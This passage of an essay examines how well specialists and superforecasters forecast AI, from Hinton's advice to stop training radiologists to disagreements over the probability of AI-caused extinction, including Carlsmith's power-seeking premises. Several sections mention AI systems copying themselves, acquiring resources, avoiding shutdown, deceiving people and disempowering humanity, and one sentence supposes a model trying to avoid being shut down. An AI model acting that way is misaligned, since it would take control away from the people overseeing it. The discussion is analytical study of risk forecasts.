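Geoffrey Hinton is the reverse case, a specialist in algorithms who made a forecast about another profession. At a conference in Toronto in 2016, he said that people should stop training radiologists. The New Republic reports that he thought it "completely obvious" that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, though he added that it might take ten. The economist Gans recalls in *I was there when Geoff Hinton said this in 2016* that two other leading AI researchers, Rich Sutton and Yoshua Bengio, were on stage and didn't object.

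The ten years are now over, and the United States has a shortage of radiologists. An economist quoted by Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* says their number has grown by about 10% in that time. Their average pay was $571,000 in 2025, up 9% in a year. In March 2026 there were about 4,333 open positions, and filling a position took an average of 130 days. According to CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study*, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics expects radiology jobs to grow by 5% between 2024 and 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations. Jones (2026) reports in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* that the San Francisco Bay Area is also short of 600 imaging technicians, a separate occupation that depends on the same demand for scans.

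Hinton said in 2025 that he had been speaking only about image analysis. That narrower forecast has done better but was still too confident. Wu (2026) writes in *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI* that AI can now detect abnormalities, measure tumours and put urgent scans first, and that some systems draft preliminary interpretations. But Wu argues that radiologists must know enough to recognise when AI is wrong.

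The narrower forecast also wouldn't justify the advice. The Decoder argues that Hinton was wrong because he confused automating a task with eliminating a job. Besides reading scans, radiologists advise other doctors and monitor patients, and some perform procedures. Medicare and Medicaid, the main US public health insurance programmes, pay for a scan only if a licensed doctor does the final reading. It is also unclear who would be responsible if an AI missed a diagnosis.

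Demand grew as well, partly because AI tools made scans cheaper and faster to produce. Radiologists' caseloads rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025. If AI had cut the time per scan by 20%, that increase would have used up all the time saved, since 0.8 × 1.25 = 1.

A radiologist could have told Hinton most of this in 2016, but might not have foreseen how well software would come to read images. Radiology training often takes five or six years, so if it had been halted in 2016, as he advised, the supply of new radiologists would have begun to fall around 2021, while caseloads were rising.

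As with LeCun's and Chomsky's failed predictions, one memorable example can't show how often specialists misjudge such questions.

### Errors about ability and errors about use

On the virology test, both groups expected AI to reach expert level later than it did, and most forecasters made the same error on other benchmarks. But forecasters overestimated how much and how soon AI would help people or replace them. Virologists, programmers, economists, machine-learning experts and Hinton all made this second error, so it isn't limited to people who build AI.

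Knowing the work reduced forecasting error for programmers but apparently not for virologists. One likely reason is that the programmers were forecasting their own performance, whereas the virologists were forecasting that of beginners. If so, accuracy depends on familiarity with the people whose performance is being forecast, as well as expertise in the field. A laboratory instructor who watches beginners fail every year might have done better than a leading virologist.

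Superforecasters were more cautious than the specialists on both kinds of question. Their lower forecasts were more accurate than the virologists' for the beginners in the laboratory, but less accurate than the AI experts' for an AI system winning olympiad gold. A general outlook could explain this without any special knowledge, as it could the experts' hopeful forecasts in the 2022 tournament.

The evidence for this pattern is limited. The laboratory trial had 77 forecasters and the programming trial had 104, but each trial had only one main outcome, so a single surprise could make a whole group's forecasts look bad. Both trials also tested models from 2025. Part of the pattern may come from the delay between a model becoming able to do something and people learning to use it well. The programmers' results fit this explanation, since AI seems to have gone from slowing them down to speeding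 them up within about a year.

Repeating the laboratory trial would help test it. After seeing the first results, the forecasters expected 7% of beginners with AI to complete the core tasks if Active Site ran the trial again in 2026, and 11% in 2030. If newer models help beginners much more than they expected, the forecasters will have underestimated AI's help after overestimating it in the first trial.

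## Disagreement over catastrophic risk

Researchers could run a second laboratory trial to check forecasts of how much AI helps beginners, but they can't test forecasts of human extinction from AI this way. People who study AI risk consider a catastrophe much more likely than superforecasters do, and months of debate have hardly changed either group's view. Both groups expect AI to become very capable, but they disagree about whether it would then escape human control and kill people on a vast scale.

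### Why nobody can score these forecasts

In the 2022 tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For an AI-caused catastrophe, the medians were 12% and 2.13%. According to Astral Codex Ten, the tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction as fewer than 5,000 people left alive.

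Waiting until 2100 wouldn't settle the question. If AI causes extinction, nobody will be left to compare the forecasts. If it doesn't, the result will only slightly favour the superforecasters, who put the chance of avoiding extinction from AI at 99.62%, compared with the experts' 97%. Someone who had trusted both groups equally should raise their trust in the superforecasters from 50% to only 50.7%. The forecasts of catastrophe are easier to test. Starting from the same equal trust, trust in the superforecasters would rise to 53% if no catastrophe happened, and trust in the experts would rise to 85% if one did.

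People also define catastrophic risk differently. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that there is no standard method for estimating "P(doom)", the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, and that "doom" can mean extinction, permanent loss of control or the collapse of civilisation. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field (2025) cites the computer scientists Yann LeCun, who puts the probability at effectively zero, and Roman Yampolskiy, who puts it at 99%.

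A single probability can also hide how little someone knows. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, uses the example of a die with a star on one face and possibly on three others. The chance of rolling a face that definitely has a star is 1/6, and the chance of rolling one that could have a star is 4/6. Two people with the same information could give either number, depending on how they understood the question. Some of the disagreement about AI may arise this way, if superforecasters count only the dangers they see evidence for and experts count every danger they can't rule out.

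Since researchers can't score the forecasts, they have looked for indirect signs of who is right. They have rewarded participants for predicting other people's answers, but a group can do that well and still be wrong about AI. They have also checked whether one side can persuade the other, but the two sides hardly persuaded each other in the tournament.

Another approach is to test whether the best near-term forecasters lean towards one side. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between accuracy on the tournament's 38 resolved questions and estimates of each long-term risk, and none was statistically significant. Only four of the 38 questions concerned AI, so the study could easily have missed a weak link. Even a strong link would be hard to interpret, because most research on forecasting skill covers events within two years.

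### Eight weeks of structured argument

In April and May 2023 the institute brought together 22 people to find out why they disagreed about AI risk. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project as an "adversarial collaboration", in which opponents work together to identify evidence that would change their minds. The 11 "sceptics" were nine superforecasters and two domain experts who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the 2022 tournament. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew a lot about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended many of them.

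The organisers chose participants because they disagreed, so the size of the gap doesn't show how far apart specialists and generalists usually are. The groups also don't divide neatly into specialists and generalists, since several of the concerned participants had strong forecasting records. But the project did show in detail what each side believed.

| Median forecast | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
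| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, after eight weeks | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills more than 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| "Powerful AI" by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| At least one very bad outcome from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

An existential catastrophe meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed the change to the public and political response to AI risk rather than to the sceptics' arguments. GPT-4 had just come out, and governments were beginning to discuss regulation.

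The two groups almost agreed on a whole-system milestone. Both thought this century would very likely bring "powerful AI", defined as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. But the sceptics expected a much longer delay between that point and AI taking charge. They argued that some important tasks would still need humans, that robots would improve more slowly than software, and that people might choose not to use such systems widely. The median sceptic gave a 20.4% chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 without being in wide use, compared with 4% for the concerned group.

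The concerned group and the sceptics disagreed most about whether AI would intentionally cause extinction by 2100. The concerned group gave this a 12% chance, 600 times the sceptics' 0.02%. For extinction through human misuse of AI, the medians were 0.5% and 0.03%, a ratio of about 17.

The similar forecasts for the next thousand years may overstate how much the two groups agree. They cover less extreme outcomes, such as the loss of half the population or a severe fall in well-being, and the groups differed widely on timing. The concerned group gave a 35% chance of one of these outcomes before 2100 and 1% between 2200 and 3023, while the sceptics gave 7.6% and 20%. The two groups would still give very different advice to a government deciding what to do this decade.

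### Why near-term events would change little

The organisers and participants proposed about 250 possible "cruxes", events that might change people's estimates of the risk, and the participants made forecasts on a few dozen of them. The best crux for reducing disagreement was whether METR or a similar evaluator would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down.

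Even this question would close only about 5% of the gap. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate the calculation with two participants, under the pseudonyms Blake and Yael, who put the risk at 0.2% and 22.9%. If an evaluator found these abilities, Yael's estimate would rise to 30.5% and Blake's would barely change, leaving them about 30 percentage points apart. If no evaluator found them, Yael's would fall to 19.4%, and the gap would be about 19 points. Both considered the second result more likely, so on average they could expect to end up about one point closer.

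The sceptics' low starting point also limited how much they could expect to change. A person's current estimate must equal the probability-weighted average of the estimates they might hold later, so someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently give more than a 10% chance to raising it to 1%. Anyone who is very confident should expect most evidence to leave their estimate about the same, so small expected changes don't prove that the sceptics are stubborn.

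General progress in AI had even less effect on people's estimates. The median sceptic gave a 20% chance that AI would solve novel mathematical problems by 2030, and the median concerned participant gave 10%. AI probably met this milestone with the proofs of 2026, so the sceptics' forecast was closer. But participants had said that such a result would change their risk estimates only slightly. The sceptics' estimate would be 0.12% with it and 0.10% without it, and the concerned group's would be 20% with it and about 24% without it.

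The participants also disagreed about how likely rapid economic growth was and what it would mean for risk. The concerned group gave a 43% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, and the sceptics gave 2%. Ten of the 22 participants thought such growth would be a sign of higher risk, eight thought it would be a sign of lower risk, and four thought it would make no difference. Some saw it as evidence that people could control very capable AI, and others as evidence that dangerous AI was close.

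For both the sceptics and the concerned group, the most informative question resolving by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. For the sceptics, it was whether the median superforecaster would raise their estimate of the risk of extinction to at least 5%. For the concerned group, it was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers, who study how to make AI pursue the goals people intend, would halve their estimates. The median sceptic would ignore those researchers completely. A disagreement will last if each side trusts only its own experts, even though it can be reasonable to follow people whose judgement you trust.

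### Faster research, but how much harm?

In 2025 METR and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a pilot survey on what would happen if AI matched top human researchers. The participants were ten superforecasters and eight experts who specialised in forecasting AI, five of whom had a relevant advanced degree or research experience in machine learning. One question was whether effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024, which would be a threefold acceleration.

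| Median forecast | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold acceleration before 2029 | 20% | 8% |
| The same, if AI beats human researchers on month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% |
| Each of four extreme events | Over 18% | Under 0.5% |

Experts and superforecasters almost agreed about acceleration once they assumed that AI could do month-long research projects better than people. But their forecasts of extreme events, such as a doubling or halving of global energy consumption within a year or a disaster on the scale of COVID-19, didn't converge even when they assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration. Experts generally took such an acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived and would transform energy use. Superforecasters expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent that.

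Both groups raised their forecasts of extreme events by similar factors when they assumed faster progress, which can widen the gap between them in percentage points. With a hypothetical factor of three, the experts' forecast would rise from 18% to 54% and the superforecasters' from 0.5% to 1.5%, so the gap would grow from 17.5 to 52.5 percentage points.

METR's later estimate that progress at Anthropic had become 1.9 times as fast makes a threefold acceleration more plausible, although it used a different measure. A threefold acceleration would favor the experts' higher initial forecast, but it wouldn't show who is right about the harm. The pilot was also very small, and METR warns that some medians are fragile because participants disagreed by several orders of magnitude.

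### Superforecasters review a chain of six premises

Joseph Carlsmith, whose estimates of the brain's computation Cotra used, also wrote a report in 2021 called *Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?* It divides the risk by 2070 into six premises and multiplies their probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier premises are true. Good Judgment later asked superforecasters to review the report and give their own probabilities. Carlsmith (2023), in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, compares their answers with his:

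| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Developers can build sufficiently capable AI by 2070 | 65% | 80% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 90% |
| Making it safe is much harder than making an unsafe version people would still use | 40% | 58% |
| Unsafe systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5% |
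| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| All six, multiplied | 5% | 0.2% |

The superforecasters gave higher probabilities than Carlsmith to the first three premises, which are about building AI and making it safe. The product of those three is 42% for them and 21% for him. The product of the last three is 0.5% for them and 25% for him, so the last three account for the entire disagreement.

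Specialists in algorithms or hardware should have their greatest advantage on the first three premises, where the superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith. The fourth and fifth depend partly on technical questions, such as how well an AI could hack computers or deceive people, but also on how governments, companies and armies would respond to warning signs. Knowing how to train a neural network is little help in predicting those responses. The sixth is largely a question of ethics, as Carlsmith points out. Without it, the estimates would still be about 5% for him and 0.5% for the superforecasters.

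The superforecasters' overall estimate was 1%, five times the product of their median answers for the separate premises. This isn't necessarily a mistake, since the product of the medians doesn't have to equal the median overall estimate. It could also be an example of the multiple-stage problem described earlier. Eli Lifland makes a related criticism in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, arguing that the report treats the task as avoiding a catastrophe, when it could ask how likely people are to reach a state in which catastrophe is very unlikely. He thinks this may bias the answers downwards.

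On a separate question, the superforecasters gave a 6% chance of existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200, assuming AGI arrived by 2070. They gave a 40% chance of AGI by 2070, which implies an overall risk of at least 2.4%. The later deadline could explain why this is higher than 1%. Even so, someone quoting "the superforecasters' estimate" could choose 0.2%, 1%, 2.4% or 6%.

Carlsmith lowered his confidence somewhat after seeing the reviews but didn't move far towards the superforecasters' estimates. According to *Power-seeking AI and existential risk*, a summary of his report, he had already raised his own estimate from 5% to more than 10%. He found most of the reviewers' written arguments unpersuasive and wasn't sure how well their skill extended to such distant events. But he acknowledged that good forecasters may be better at weighing considerations than at explaining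 how they do it, in which case their arguments aren't a fair test of their forecasts. Some of the reviewers were also AI experts, so the comparison isn't simply between a specialist and generalists.

### Would more time or better experts have helped?

Like Peter McCluskey, another participant in the 2022 tournament found its discussions too thin. Commenting on Carlsmith's article, this participant wrote that their group had hardly argued and that most superforecasters hadn't engaged deeply with the case for AI risk. If both are right, the failure to converge in 2022 is weak evidence about how persuasive either side's arguments were.

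The 2023 project tested whether lack of time explained the disagreement. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Moderators ran about 35 hour-long calls between members of the two groups, and the sceptics could question specialists from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. By the end, each group could list the other's best arguments in much the same terms the other used. Their forecasts still differed by more than a factor of 100, so lack of time is unlikely to be the main reason.

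However, the sceptics had already kept their estimates below 1% through four months of debate, so they may have been harder to persuade than a typical superforecaster. The project also drew most of its case for concern from people who study AI safety. An engineer who had watched a new model try to avoid being shut down might have been more convincing to sceptics who wanted demonstrations instead of theory.

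### Knowledge and self-selection

If experts are more worried because they know more, concern should rise with relevant knowledge. In Field's survey of 111 people with training or experience in machine learning, it rose with one kind of knowledge but not another. "Instrumental convergence" is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same subgoals, such as self-preservation. Only 21% of respondents said they knew the idea well or fairly well. Those who knew it better were less likely to think that catastrophic risks were overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounted for about 5% of the variation in their answers.

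The gap was larger on whether we could always turn off an AI that behaved badly. Among people familiar with "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors), 15% thought we could, compared with 41% of the rest.

People who knew more about machine learning weren't more concerned. The safety researchers were the most worried but slightly less familiar than others with technical concepts such as Markov random fields, a type of statistical model. On a scale from 1 to 5, their average agreement that catastrophic risks were overstated was 1.57, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. Academics and industry staff are closer to component specialists, so it would be misleading to call this a dispute between people who understand AI and people who don't. Field quotes Yampolskiy's point that expertise in one branch of AI isn't expertise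 in AI safety.

These results don't show that learning about AI safety makes people worried. People who are already worried are more likely to study it and learn its vocabulary, and people who learn the vocabulary of any school of thought tend to agree with it, whether or not it is right. Fewer than a dozen safety researchers may also account for much of the correlation across the whole sample. About 10% of the people Field contacted responded, and those interested in AI safety may have been more likely to do so.

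The survey included a small experiment that could have helped distinguish between the two explanations. Field randomly assigned each person one of four short texts, including a warning by the AI researcher Stuart Russell and a news article that didn't mention extinction. Opinions hardly changed, and the choice of text made no clear difference. This is some evidence against the idea that sceptics just haven't heard the arguments, but a few minutes' reading can't replace years of study. A better test would choose students for a long AI safety course at random from a pool of applicants, then compare their views a year later with those of the applicants who weren't chosen.

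The risk experts in the 2022 tournament had also largely selected themselves, and many had links to a movement whose members have long worried about AI. Their average estimate therefore isn't what a typical informed person would conclude after studying the evidence. They could still be right, just as some people who study pandemics chose the subject because they had correctly understood the danger. Superforecasters are a selected group too, chosen mostly for their accuracy on short-range geopolitical questions.

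### Which past cases are relevant?

The sceptics generally reasoned that the world changes slowly, so the rapid extinction of humanity seemed very unlikely. The concerned group started from cases in which a more intelligent species arrived and less intelligent ones died out, as many large mammals did after humans reached new continents. Both groups took an outside view, but they used different past cases. A forecaster can be skilled at applying base rates without knowing which cases resemble advanced AI.

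Answers from the 2022 tournament fit this explanation. Astral Codex Ten points out that experts and superforecasters gave similar answers about risks with long historical records, such as global warming and natural pandemics, but disagreed about events that had never happened. The superforecasters expected AGI to arrive later, but that explains only part of the disagreement about AI. When the organisers told them to assume AGI by 2070, their median estimate of extinction rose from 0.38% to 1%, still only a third of the experts' estimate, which didn't assume AGI.

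Past forecasts give each side some support, since superforecasters underestimated AI's abilities but forecasters in general often overestimated its effects on people's work. The superforecasters' biggest disagreement with Carlsmith was also about effects, but the comparison is weak because slow adoption protects people only from AI they have to choose to use, not from AI that has escaped human control.

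Concerned participants were also more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several logical steps, while sceptics doubted that such arguments were useful for forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute suggests studying whether people who trust these arguments forecast more accurately on other subjects. Researchers could do that without waiting for evidence about AI.

### Wording and very small probabilities

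The wording of a question can change estimates of extinction risk far more than the choice of respondents does. Bouchard describes a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute published in 2023. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when respondents answered with a percentage, but 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" and were given examples of other unlikely events, such as being struck by lightning. The first estimate is 750,000 times the second, whereas the AI experts' estimate in the 2022 tournament was only eight times the superforecasters'.

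Neither version is neutral. Asking for a percentage encourages people to choose whole numbers, and the smallest one above zero is 1%. The examples may have helped people think about small probabilities, or simply suggested that the answer should be tiny. Connacher Murphy of the institute described the problem as the difficulty of measuring low probabilities, as distinct from ordinary wording bias, and said the institute was testing for such effects in its expert panel.

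Experts and superforecasters in the tournament answered the same questions, so wording alone can't explain why they disagreed. Superforecasters have more practice with small probabilities and may be more willing to write 0.3% where someone else would write 1% or 3%. But that habit alone should make the two groups differ by about the same factor on every threat. Experts also gave higher probabilities than superforecasters to extinction from nuclear weapons and biological threats, but Rosenberg and colleagues report that the difference was much larger for AI.
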